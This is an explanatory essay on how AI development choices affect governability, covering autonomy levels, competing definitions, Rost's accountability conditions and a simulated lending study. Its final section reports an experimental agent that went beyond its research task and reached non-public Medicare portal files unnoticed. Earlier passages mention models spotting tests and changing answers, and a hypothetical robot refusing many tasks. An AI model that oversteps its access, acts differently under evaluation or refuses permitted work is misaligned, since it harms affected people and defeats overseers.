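# How the way AI is developed affects whether it can be governed

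## How AI systems are built and put to use

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers broadly to computer systems that perform tasks which usually take human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising faces or sorting applications. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and technical checks people use to direct those systems and hold someone answerable for the results. Much of the debate about governance is about which rules to apply to the technology as it exists. Some researchers and policy writers focus on how developers build an AI system, which they argue largely determines whether anyone can later know what it is doing, direct it, correct it and stop it. This is roughly what governability means.

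### From training data to a working system

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into a label. Most leading models are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple connected units. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and they largely determine what the model produces. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It adjusts them slightly when the output on an example is wrong, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, contrasts the patterns a network learns this way with the hand-written instructions of ordinary software. The file of a finished model contains a very long list of numbers and no readable rules.

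Pretraining is the first and usually the broadest stage of training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, from which it learns general patterns. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, adapts the model for use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and penalises those that score badly. The scores can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs.

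Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do this. A hundred thousand such chips would need twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice, since no data centre runs at its peak. Some legal rules apply only above a set amount of training computation.

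Inference is the running of a trained model, as when someone types a question into a chatbot. It used to take relatively little computation. Reasoning models changed that because they write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and each step takes computation. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains in capability come more from post-training and extra computation at the time of use than from larger models alone. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 paper by OpenAI's own researchers, reports that weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for the company's large reasoning models between 20 April and 22 November, compared with 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds.

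An AI product is a system that combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions through tools, such as a web browser or a company's database. The software that connects the model to its tools and keeps it on the task is called scaffolding. The same model can be used in a plain chatbot or an agent.

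Researchers define agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, includes a system only if it works with little oversight, breaks a high-level goal into at least three tool calls on its own, can change things in its environment and handles a variety of tasks. The last condition excludes specialised agents, such as one that only reviews contracts. That makes sense for a catalogue of the most influential products, but it is too narrow for comparing ways of building AI, since specialised systems can also take actions.

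Most AI systems involve a developer, which builds the model, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work or products. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is a deployer. The roles can overlap. Bengio and colleagues also count an organisation as a developer if it adapts someone else's model, so the bank would become one if it retrained the model on its own customer letters.

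### Five choices

A development paradigm is a shared way of building AI. Paradigms differ mainly in five choices: what developers train, on what data, at what scale, who does the training, and how the result acts in the world.

A developer can aim to build general-purpose AI, which performs many kinds of task, or narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The boundary between the two is fuzzy. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to several other problems.

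An AI system can use one large model for all its work or divide the work among several. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing it. In the proposed design, a small general model, called an orchestrator, splits a request into parts and sends each part to a specialist model. A question about a new drug might go partly to a legal model and partly to a biochemistry model, and the system would then reconcile their answers. An organisation could replace one specialist without retraining the rest. The paper is a preprint by advocates of the approach, and it mostly proposes how such "societies" of models could work, rather than reporting results from one in use.

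Another choice is whether a system only predicts or also acts. A predictor returns an estimate, label or forecast, and a person or other software then acts on it. An agent takes the action itself, such as sending an email or changing a record. The difference is often in the scaffolding and permissions rather than the weights, so a deployer can turn a predictor into an agent without new training.

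Training can also be centralised or spread among many parties. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. Two techniques reduce this concentration. Decentralised training divides a run among separate computers or data centres. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, but a strong teacher must already exist. Many parties can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, even though a single company may well have trained it.

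Lastly, a developer can accept an opaque system or build one that can be checked. Large neural networks are opaque by default. The alternatives include models whose workings a person can follow, and systems that must express their reasoning in a formal language so that another program can check each step. Belova and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems by pairing a learned model with an engine that derives each step by fixed logical rules. Most fields have no formal language comparable to that of mathematics, and much of Belova and colleagues' proposal is to build substitutes, such as maps of the known facts in a domain and how they relate.

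These choices often occur together, but each can be made independently. A hospital could train a narrow model whose workings nobody can interpret. A general model might do nothing except answer questions, and a single company might train every specialist in a modular system. Assessing the choices separately is useful because people who argue for a "safer" paradigm often change three or four of them at once and then credit the benefit to one.

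### The dominant combination

Belova and colleagues describe the industry's main approach as scaling one generalist model on data from the whole internet. The larger developers also train their models centrally, keep the weights closed and increasingly sell the models as agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Customers cannot download the weights of any of these models and can use them only through an API, a connection that carries requests to the model and answers back.

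Agents built on these models are spreading through workplaces. Nudge Security, which monitors software use for its customers, found OpenAI's products in 96.9% of the organisations it observed and Anthropic's in 94.5%. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven. These figures, from Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), cover one vendor's customers, who may well use more AI than other organisations, and a tool's presence is little indication of how much work it does. The figures are consistent with Staufer and colleagues' finding, based on public documents, that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A buyer who compares several agents may therefore be comparing different scaffolding around the same few models.

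### How much an agent does alone

The term "agent" doesn't specify how much a system does without asking its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far designers let an agent operate without its user's involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
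|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on request | Controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edits the plan; takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice along the way | Comments, pauses, requests changes; may be unable to take over directly |
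| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Reads the activity log; has an emergency off-switch |

The main claim of "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. In the paper's example, a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. At level 1, the user picks the sources and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent chooses its own datasets and returns to the user only to get a password or confirm the report's format. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if it must wait for the user before every action, and a weak one can operate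 at level 5, the highest, if the task is easy.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, by which they mean its capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, agency depends heavily on the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it still has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. A deployer can therefore adjust what the agent can access and, separately, how often it must stop and ask.

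The essay is conceptual and tests no agents, but companies do seem to decide separately whether to use agents and how much to let them do. In a November 2026 study of large US companies, PYMNTS, a business news and research firm, found that 89% used agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Most would limit them to reading company directories.

The scale does not show whether a human is involved, which matters for governance. A "user" is whoever issues the request, and that can be another AI agent. Two agents that consult each other constantly could both count as level 2 while no human takes part. The scale also omits people whom a decision affects but who never asked the agent for anything.

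### A benefits agency with three options

A hypothetical public agency that pays housing benefit illustrates the choices. It receives several thousand claims a month, each with a form, payslips, a tenancy agreement and bank statements. Caseworkers check every claim against the eligibility rules and pay it, refuse it or ask for more documents. The backlog is long, and the agency wants AI to screen the claims so that simple ones move quickly and doubtful ones go to an experienced caseworker.

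The agency could buy a general agent from a software company, and the agent would probably run on a large closed-weight model from another firm. It could read the whole file, look up the rules, query the tax records, draft a letter to the claimant and, with permission, enter the decision. The agency would be a deployer and would not have trained any part of the system.

The agency could build a narrow classifier, a model that assigns each claim to a category such as "pay", "refuse" or "review". Its staff or a contractor would train the model on past claims and their outcomes, so the agency would be responsible for developing the model as well as deploying it. The classifier would not write letters or look up records. It could be a neural network or a points formula short enough to print on one page.

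The agency could instead assemble several specialised models. One would extract income and rent from the documents, another would look for contradictions between the documents, and a component with the eligibility rules in formal code would work out the entitlement. A small orchestrator would pass each claim from one component to the next. The parts might come from different suppliers, and the agency or an integrator would have to make them work together.

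Whichever it chooses, the agency must also decide the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. Benefit claims are numerous, which favors level 4, but a tenant can lose their home because of a wrong refusal, which favors level 1. The user here is the caseworker, not the claimant, so even a level 1 system doesn't guarantee the claimant a say. The level of autonomy matters even for the classifier, which only makes predictions. If the agency's software sends a refusal letter whenever the classifier returns "refuse", no caseworker takes part in that decision.

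## What it means for an AI system to be governable

Whichever option the benefits agency chooses, its managers will want to know whether they can govern it. That depends partly on what "govern" means. Political scientists wrote about governability for decades before anyone applied the word to AI, and defence departments and AI researchers have since given it their own meanings. They disagree mostly about whether the thing that has to be governable is the model, the machine and its off-switch, the office that uses it or a whole sector of society.

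### An idea from fisheries

The fullest account of governability comes from Jan Kooiman, a Dutch political scientist, and the researchers who applied his work to fishing. *Interactive Governance and Governability* (Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues, 2008) defines governability as the overall capacity for governance of any societal entity or system, and divides that entity into three parts. In a fishery, the system-to-be-governed runs from the ecosystem through the boats and processors to the consumer. The governing system consists of the governments, companies and civil society groups that steer it. The third part is the interactions between the two, with permits, taxes and fines going one way and votes, protests and boycotts going the other.

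Kooiman and his co-authors object to treating governability as a quality of the governing system alone. Tropical coastal waters are generally more diverse and complex than temperate ones, so a fisheries ministry that manages temperate waters well might struggle with tropical ones, even with the same staff and budget.

*Interactive governance and governability* (Kooiman, 2016) names four major variables: diversity, complexity, dynamics and scale. Diversity is how much the parts of a system differ, and complexity is how they connect with each other and with their surroundings. Dynamics are the tensions that make the system change. Scale is the range of space and time over which all this happens.

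The variables also apply fairly well to the benefits agency. Its claimants include students, pensioners and self-employed people with irregular incomes (diversity). Its agent might combine tax records, a rulebook and a model that another company runs (complexity), and that company might update the model without warning (dynamics). The same model could serve hundreds of other offices, and a wrong refusal could take months to reach a tribunal (scale). *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI systems are themselves complex in the economist Herbert Simon's sense, meaning that someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction still can't easily work out how the whole will behave. Large neural networks fit this description well.

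On this account, governability depends on how well the governors' abilities match what governing the system requires. When the two don't match, governance fails, and people can fix this either by increasing the governors' abilities or by making the system easier to govern. For example, an agency that can't afford more auditors could buy a simpler system.

The main criticism comes from within fisheries research. In *Reconstructing Governability*, Song, Johnsen and Morrison argue that nobody is likely ever to complete a full assessment. The published framework has four stages, which cover the problem, the properties of all three components, the fit of the governing system and the quality of the interactions. Existing studies have worked through one or two stages each. Even a complete assessment would produce no overall result, because nobody has proposed a meaningful way to combine the findings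 from each stage. Researchers can, however, make rough comparisons. *Reconstructing Governability* cites a study, which it calls impressionistic, that ranked aquaculture as more governable than capture fisheries or coastal zones because owner-operators run it in a fairly simple way. AI researchers should probably also expect rankings of similar systems rather than a score.

Song and colleagues also argue that the distinction between governor and governed becomes less clear when a group governs itself, as a remote island community might. An AI company is in a similar position when it writes the safety rules for its own models and then tests whether the models comply. An analyst who starts by sorting people into "governing" and "governed" may therefore see a division that doesn't exist.

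Their alternative treats governability as something that governors and the governed produce together. Governors can do only as much as the response of the governed allows, and they also reshape what they govern. Norwegian fishers under quotas, for example, gradually accepted new practices, mostly because of technical and symbolic devices rather than overt regulation. Caseworkers could likewise start to describe claims in whatever terms their software accepts. But the alternative is harder to use and, by the paper's own account, weak at generating policy recommendations.

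### Definitions for AI

The US Department of Defense made "governable" one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020. It committed to designing systems that do their intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if they show unintended behaviour. The earlier wording in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* allowed for "human or automated disengagement", while the adopted text does not specify whether a person or a machine disengages the system. NATO's principles also include governability, according to *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

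In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2025) summarise the US principle as a model's susceptibility to control by its developers "and/or" deployers. They note that a model can follow its developer's intentions and still conflict with its deployer's goals, as when a government wants to gather intelligence and the developer's rules protect privacy. In such a case, a model that obeys one party looks ungovernable to the other.

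It is unclear how much influence the 2020 principle still has. Defense One (2026) reported that a newer Pentagon strategy redefines "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The defence definition covers a machine and the people who can switch it off. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) defines governability more broadly, as the degree to which an organisation can know, interpret, act on and correct an AI system-in-use from the governance boundary it has chosen. A system-in-use is the model or tool together with the workflow, staff, habits and rules around it. The boundary marks what the organisation treats as its responsibility. If a caseworker at an agency approves every AI suggestion without reading it, that habit is a defect in the system when the agency's boundary includes its caseworkers,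 but is outside the system when the boundary covers only the software.

Simons and Broniatowski compared two systems for a lender: a conventional model that scores loan applications, and a "copilot" built on a language model that helps staff assess them. They had GPT-5.5 play four roles, from executive to system owner, and apply a US risk management framework to three difficult scenarios. Another AI then rated the 120 responses. The framework fully fitted the scoring model in all 60 responses about it, but it fitted the copilot in only 33 of 60. In the scenario where staff had come to rely too heavily on the copilot, 16 of 20 responses described the system well enough to govern it, but none offered a convincing way to reduce the risk. These results come from an unreviewed preprint with no human participants, so they are weak evidence about real lenders, but they illustrate why the definition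 separates knowing about a problem from correcting it.

Some researchers locate governability in the model instead. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a preprint, defines it as a measurable property, namely whether people can detect and correct a model's errors before it acts. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) similarly defines it as flagging errors before they take effect. A model-level property would stay the same in every office that used the model for the same task, whereas Simons and Broniatowski would expect the governability of the system-in-use to vary between offices.

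*AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, sets the strictest criterion. It calls an AI institution, meaning a long-running set of agents with tools and memory, "strongly governable" only if everything it does to the outside world must pass a gatekeeper, which allows, rejects or quarantines each action. The gatekeeper must decide, then record the decision, before the action can take effect. Someone must later be able to replay the record and reach the same classification. An institution that fails any of these requirements isn't strongly governable, though it may still work well.

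The criterion also applies to changes that have no outside effect yet. If the agency's agent gains access to a new database or starts a second copy of itself, it hasn't affected any claimant, but it can now do more. Romanchuk and Bondar therefore require review of the expansion itself. This is sensible, since an agent could otherwise accumulate permissions for months without taking any action that looked wrong.

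However, the guarantee holds only if the list of channels through which the system can affect the world is complete, as the paper acknowledges. The paper lists eight types of channel, including networks, money and communication, but it is a formal specification, so an organisation that adopts it would still have to find every channel in its own software.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that governance is a relationship between those who govern and what they govern, and that it doesn't require absolute control. Governments rarely control companies or drivers completely. They set rules, enforce them, settle disputes and hold people accountable, often through incentives such as fines or legal protections. Ball writes about the companies that build the most advanced AI, which he prefers to regulate instead of individual models,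 partly because developers update model weights almost weekly. His standard for success is "a modicum of order". An unreviewed email, which is a failure under the strict criterion, could on Ball's view be a routine violation that someone notices and penalises.

At the benefits agency, the definitions would pick out quite different failures.

| Definition | What has to be governable | Example of a failure |
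|---|---|---|
| Balance of capacity and needs | The whole arrangement | The supplier updates the model faster than the agency's two auditors can check it |
| Defence | The machine | Staff notice that the agent is refusing every student and can't turn it off |
| System-in-use | The tool and the work around it, within a chosen boundary | Caseworkers approve whatever the agent suggests, and no manager can see or change this |
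| Strict criterion | Every route to an outside effect | The agent sends one letter through a channel that nobody reviews |
| Relationship | The conduct of those under the rules | The supplier ignores the agency's rules and faces no consequences |

### What governability is not

An AI system is governable to the extent that efforts to govern it can succeed. An agency can have an AI committee, a policy and a monthly dashboard and still be unable to find out why its AI agent refused a claim.

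Governability also differs from safety. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a preprint on testing robots and other AI agents that act physically, gives the example of a robot that avoids unsafe actions by refusing many tasks, yet provides no timely human review and no usable record for auditors. Such a robot is safe in a narrow sense but hard to govern. Conversely, a system that people can easily inspect and stop may still cause harm before anyone intervenes.

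Alignment means that an AI system's goals match what people intended. A well-aligned system would need less correction, but an agency couldn't confirm that it was aligned without a way to inspect it. Intentions also change. If parliament raises the income limit for housing benefit, a system that perfectly matches last year's intentions will refuse people who now qualify, so someone has to be able to update it.

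Corrigibility, meaning that an AI system doesn't resist correction or shutdown, is closer to governability. Pistillo and Stix distinguish it from control measures, such as monitoring or human approval, which limit the harm a model can do even if it does resist. A model could be corrigible even if nobody had the authority, skill or access to correct it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a preprint on AI governance, extends the term to cover this problem. It argues that for governance to be corrigible, institutions need both the authority to compel changes and the technical means to make them.

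A system can adapt and still be governable. Alglave (2026), a computer scientist, distinguishes bounded agentic systems from "governable adaptive" ones in the opinion column *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*. In a bounded system, people decide beforehand what the agent can see, which tools it can use and when it must stop. An adaptive system can go beyond those settings, for example by turning one component into a coordinator of others, as long as it stays within explicit rules and openly delegates any new authority. A bounded benefits agent could read only the documents in the file, while an adaptive one could also request a landlord's records if a rule allowed that for contradictory claims.

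Alglave's label is slightly misleading, since a bounded system should generally be easier to govern. She says that bounded systems already seem hard to control with current technology, partly because language models can disregard their instructions, and that adaptive systems seem harder still. The distinction matters because, under the strict criterion, an organisation can let a system grow if it reviews each expansion.

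### Three hard cases

Suppose the agency's classifier has never harmed a claimant, as far as anyone knows, but it keeps no records and the supplier won't let anyone examine it. Staff can unplug it, so it has the off-switch that the defence definition requires, but the switch is little help if they can't tell when to use it. The classifier clearly fails the system-in-use definition, because nobody can know or interpret what it does.

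Without records, the classifier fails the strict criterion. The same opaque classifier could pass if a gatekeeper checked and recorded each of its decisions, because Romanchuk and Bondar don't require anyone to reconstruct what happens inside a model. People can therefore audit a system's actions without understanding its reasoning. Kooiman's account is the most lenient, since a harmless system requires little governing. But an audit is supposed to check whether a system is harmless, so the classifier without records should count as poorly governable, even if it later turns out to have been right every time.

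**An obedient system with an unaccountable owner.** Suppose the agent does whatever the agency's director orders, including stopping, and the director answers to nobody. The director tells it to delay every claim from one district. The agent is corrigible, and it satisfies the defence definition because its deployer has full control. It can even satisfy the strict criterion, since a gatekeeper could enforce the director's policy. Under the system-in-use definition, the result depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The system is highly governable by the director but hardly governable at all by a court or a claimant.

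*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Others must be able to observe someone's conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. The agent meets all three conditions in relation to the director, who meets none of them in relation to anyone. Fisheries researchers faced a similar problem, and Song and colleagues describe a later version of Kooiman's idea with two axes, the capacity to govern and the norms and values that guide it. The director would score well only on capacity. A definition of governability that ignores who governs would therefore rate an efficient tyranny highly.

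**A system that people can switch off only by causing severe harm.** Suppose that after five years the agency has dismissed most of the caseworkers who could process claims by hand. The off-switch still works, but using it would leave thousands of tenants without rent money. The system satisfies the defence definition and the strict criterion, because neither limits how much harm stopping the system may cause. But the supplier knows that no manager would use the switch except in a disaster.

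The fisheries framework handles this case better because its measures include the cost and reversibility of a proposed solution. Alglave's conditions for trust also include "survivability", which means that a system falls back safely to manual handling when it fails. The agency lost that option when it dismissed its staff, even though the software hadn't changed. Another agency with the same agent and a full team of caseworkers could switch the agent off and lose only a week. How easily a system can be stopped therefore depends on what people can use instead.

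### A working definition

From here on, governability means the degree to which those entitled to know, direct, correct and stop a system or institution can do so. "Can" means with a burden they could realistically bear. For AI, the system is normally the system-in-use, and anyone claiming that it is governable should state where its boundary lies and who is governing it.

The definition doesn't settle who is entitled. Law often does, as when it gives a claimant the right to appeal, but people can reasonably dispute whether a supplier, a regulator or a court should have the final say. The definition also doesn't solve the problem of adding up that Song and colleagues identified. A one-page points formula may be easy to understand but hard to stop if the agency has come to depend on it, while a neural network backed by a full team of caseworkers may be hard to understand but easy to stop.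 There is no formula for deciding which system is more governable overall.

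## What makes an institution that uses AI governable

A director whose AI agent obeys every order can have complete control over it without owing anyone an explanation. Control is the owner's power over the machine, while accountability is the owner's obligation to answer to the people it affects and to the courts, auditors and legislators who act for them. Engineers can improve control with a better off-switch or a more obedient model without making the owner any more accountable.

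An obedient system can make its owner harder to hold to account. If the director told human caseworkers to delay every claim from one district, some might refuse, and one might well tell a journalist. An agent that follows every instruction removes that check. An owner with full control can't plausibly blame the machine, though this only helps if somebody is able to question the owner. The people and bodies that steer, which Kooiman called the governing system, therefore have to be governable too.

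### Six conditions for legitimate authority

The preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) offers one way to assess such institutions, using six conditions taken from political theory and AI safety research. Each condition is necessary, so an arrangement that fails one is inadequate however well it does on the others. Rost accepts that no existing institution meets all six perfectly.

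Legitimacy, in the sense Rost takes from the philosopher John Rawls, requires those in power to justify their decisions with reasons that everyone bound by them could understand and reasonably accept. Being right isn't enough. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that people who know more therefore have a right to give orders. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court drew roughly this distinction between expertise and authority when it let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but not use it to determine the sentence.

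An institution is accountable when it meets Bovens's three conditions. Central banks are the best-developed example. They publish minutes, their heads testify before legislatures, and politicians decide whom to appoint next.

Rost's definition of corrigibility draws on AI safety and the constitutional theory of emergency powers. It requires that identifiable human institutions have the authority to override or dissolve an arrangement, and that they can use this authority without abilities they lack. A Roman dictator had full authority in an emergency, but for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the institution worked because the dictator's advantage over everyone else was limited and staying would have hurt him politically.

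The idea of non-domination comes from Philip Pettit, a theorist of republicanism. On his account, people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that person never uses it. A benefits office that treats claimants kindly still dominates them if they cannot effectively contest a refusal.

Subsidiarity is the principle that authority should sit at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. Andreas Follesdal, whose account Rost follows, adds that communities have reason to govern themselves even when somebody else would do it better. Effectiveness and self-government can conflict. If a national AI system decided housing claims more accurately than town offices, it would be more effective to move the work to the national level, and the value of self-government would be the only reason to leave it with the towns.

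An institution is resilient only if its failures stay contained. Rost draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources and on the political scientist James Scott's work on failed central planning. Several overlapping bodies are generally safer than one, because if one fails, another can take over. The agency that dismissed its caseworkers gave up this protection.

The six conditions depend on a further one, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. Overseers must be able to evaluate independently what they oversee, as legislators with staff economists can check for themselves whether a central bank hit its inflation target. While this holds, the checks work separately, so a bank can be vague about its reasoning and still have to answer to a committee. But if a system's abilities far exceed those of its overseers, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail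 together, because people who can't follow a decision can't judge the reasons for it, question it or contest it.

Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack the tools or permission to examine its reasoning, a problem they may be able to fix. It is incomprehensible if no human could follow its reasoning even with full access, and only incomprehensibility makes legitimacy impossible in principle.

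Rost applies the framework to a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, and finds structural failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Rost raises the obvious objection that a test built from democratic theory is bound to fail a ruler nobody can understand, and replies that the test gives varied results for existing institutions. Those results show that the test can tell ordinary institutions apart, but not that any system far beyond human ability could pass it. The verdict on superintelligence therefore seems to follow largely from the definitions, and the framework is more informative about existing institutions.

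### How six arrangements scored

Rost's second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements on a four-point scale from strong to failing. Five are ordered roughly by the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers, from smallest to largest. The other is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and is included because people often propose it as a model for governing AI.

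| Condition | Sentencing software in US state courts | US regulation of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
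| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six cases and legitimacy in four. The paper suggests that these two fare worst because they require people to understand what a system is doing, whereas corrigibility mostly requires power. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recall a medical device without knowing how its software works. It can also approve in advance a plan that specifies which changes a manufacturer may make to an AI device and which need a new review. The UK institute has considerable expertise, but it fails on corrigibility because it can't block a release or compel a company to provide a model.

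Disclosure would solve some of these problems. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and outsiders can't check it mainly because its developer claims it is a trade secret. A court order or a new law could change that. But the paper also cites evidence that leading models can recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers, so an evaluator with full access to such a model might still not know how it will behave in ordinary use.

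The ranking of dimensions is fragile. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four cases and resilience in three. According to the paper, another analyst could reasonably lower the EU's resilience score to "strained", which would make the two equal. Rost, who designed the framework, chose the cases and gave every rating, recommends that independent raters repeat the exercise.

The paper also can't separate the effect of capable AI from the effect of weak institutions. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable models and have the weakest design, but they are voluntary because companies made them so. Leaving out that case and the IAEA, the numbers of strained or failing scores, from sentencing software to the UK institute, are three, one, three and four, which show no clear trend. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses, and the ratings cover institutions' design more than their performance.

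### Where a framework loses its hold

Rost's ratings cover regulators and whole industries, while the lending study by Simons and Broniatowski examines one organisation. It tested the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with GPT-5.5 playing four roles: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner, who looks after the tool day to day. Each faced a poorly justified loan refusal, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and staff who had drifted into relying on the tool. The researchers ran every combination of role, tool and scenario five times.

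In all 120 responses, the simulated employee understood the problem and could turn the framework into tasks suited to the role. The difficulty was getting the work to someone who could act on it. The roles nearest the tool would see a problem first but could do the least about it. The AI rater found a strong connection to authority in all 30 responses from the enterprise executive, 19 of 30 from the line executive, 6 of 30 from the middle manager and 3 of 30 from the system owner.

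This result is nearly built into the design, since an executive has authority by definition. Simons and Broniatowski say it reflects where authority lies and isn't evidence that executives reason better. Their simulated staff also knew who could decide what, which real employees often don't.

The framework fell short mainly on the language-model copilot. An auditor can check the conventional scoring model's score and threshold, but the copilot affects which facts an underwriter notices and how the underwriter words the reasons for a refusal. Only 37 of 60 copilot responses kept a clear link between the copilot's intended and actual use, and 34 kept the risk, the evidence and the power to correct it inside the lender's chosen boundary. For the scoring model, all 60 responses did both.

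This limited what governance could achieve. An AI rated the 120 responses from simulated staff and judged that 57 improved governance, for example by clarifying who was responsible. Only 22 of those also had a plausible way to reduce risk, 17 for the scoring model and five for the copilot. Where the framework didn't fully fit the copilot, 19 responses improved governance, but none of them had a plausible way to reduce risk.

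### Whether more rules can mean less control

An organisation that finds such a gap often responds by adding a committee. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, proposes that this can make matters worse. It distinguishes governance formalisation (visible structures such as policies and ethics boards) from governance control (the ability to change or stop a system), and hypothesises that regulatory pressure can increase formalisation while reducing control.

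The paper describes four ways this could happen. Authority can be split among compliance, legal, security and audit teams. Some new bodies can be symbolic, such as an ethics committee with no veto. Control can move to suppliers when the organisation depends on their models and compliance tools but remains answerable for the results. Authority can also become paralysed because nobody dares to act until every reviewer has agreed. At the benefits agency, a manager who wanted to pause the agent might need approval from four departments and cooperation from the supplier, while claimants continued to be wrongly refused.

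Sociologists have long argued that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate and then ignore them. The inversion hypothesis goes further by treating the new structures as a cause of the lost control.

Nobody has tested this. The paper collects no data, presents its propositions as exploratory and doesn't argue against regulation. According to the paper, the effect should be strongest where AI is complex, suppliers are powerful and internal authority is weak, but those conditions could weaken control even without new rules. A fair test would compare similar organisations before and after a regulation and measure how quickly each could pause a system. Simons and Broniatowski found results consistent with authority getting lost between levels, but they varied roles and tools, not the amount of regulation.

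### The Medicare portal, date by date

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregate figures for researchers and is separate from the systems that process claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". The case is useful because it left a written record. In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges by date.

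The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. According to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent was assigned to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI had the power to stop the agent, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had the power to close the portal, but neither noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

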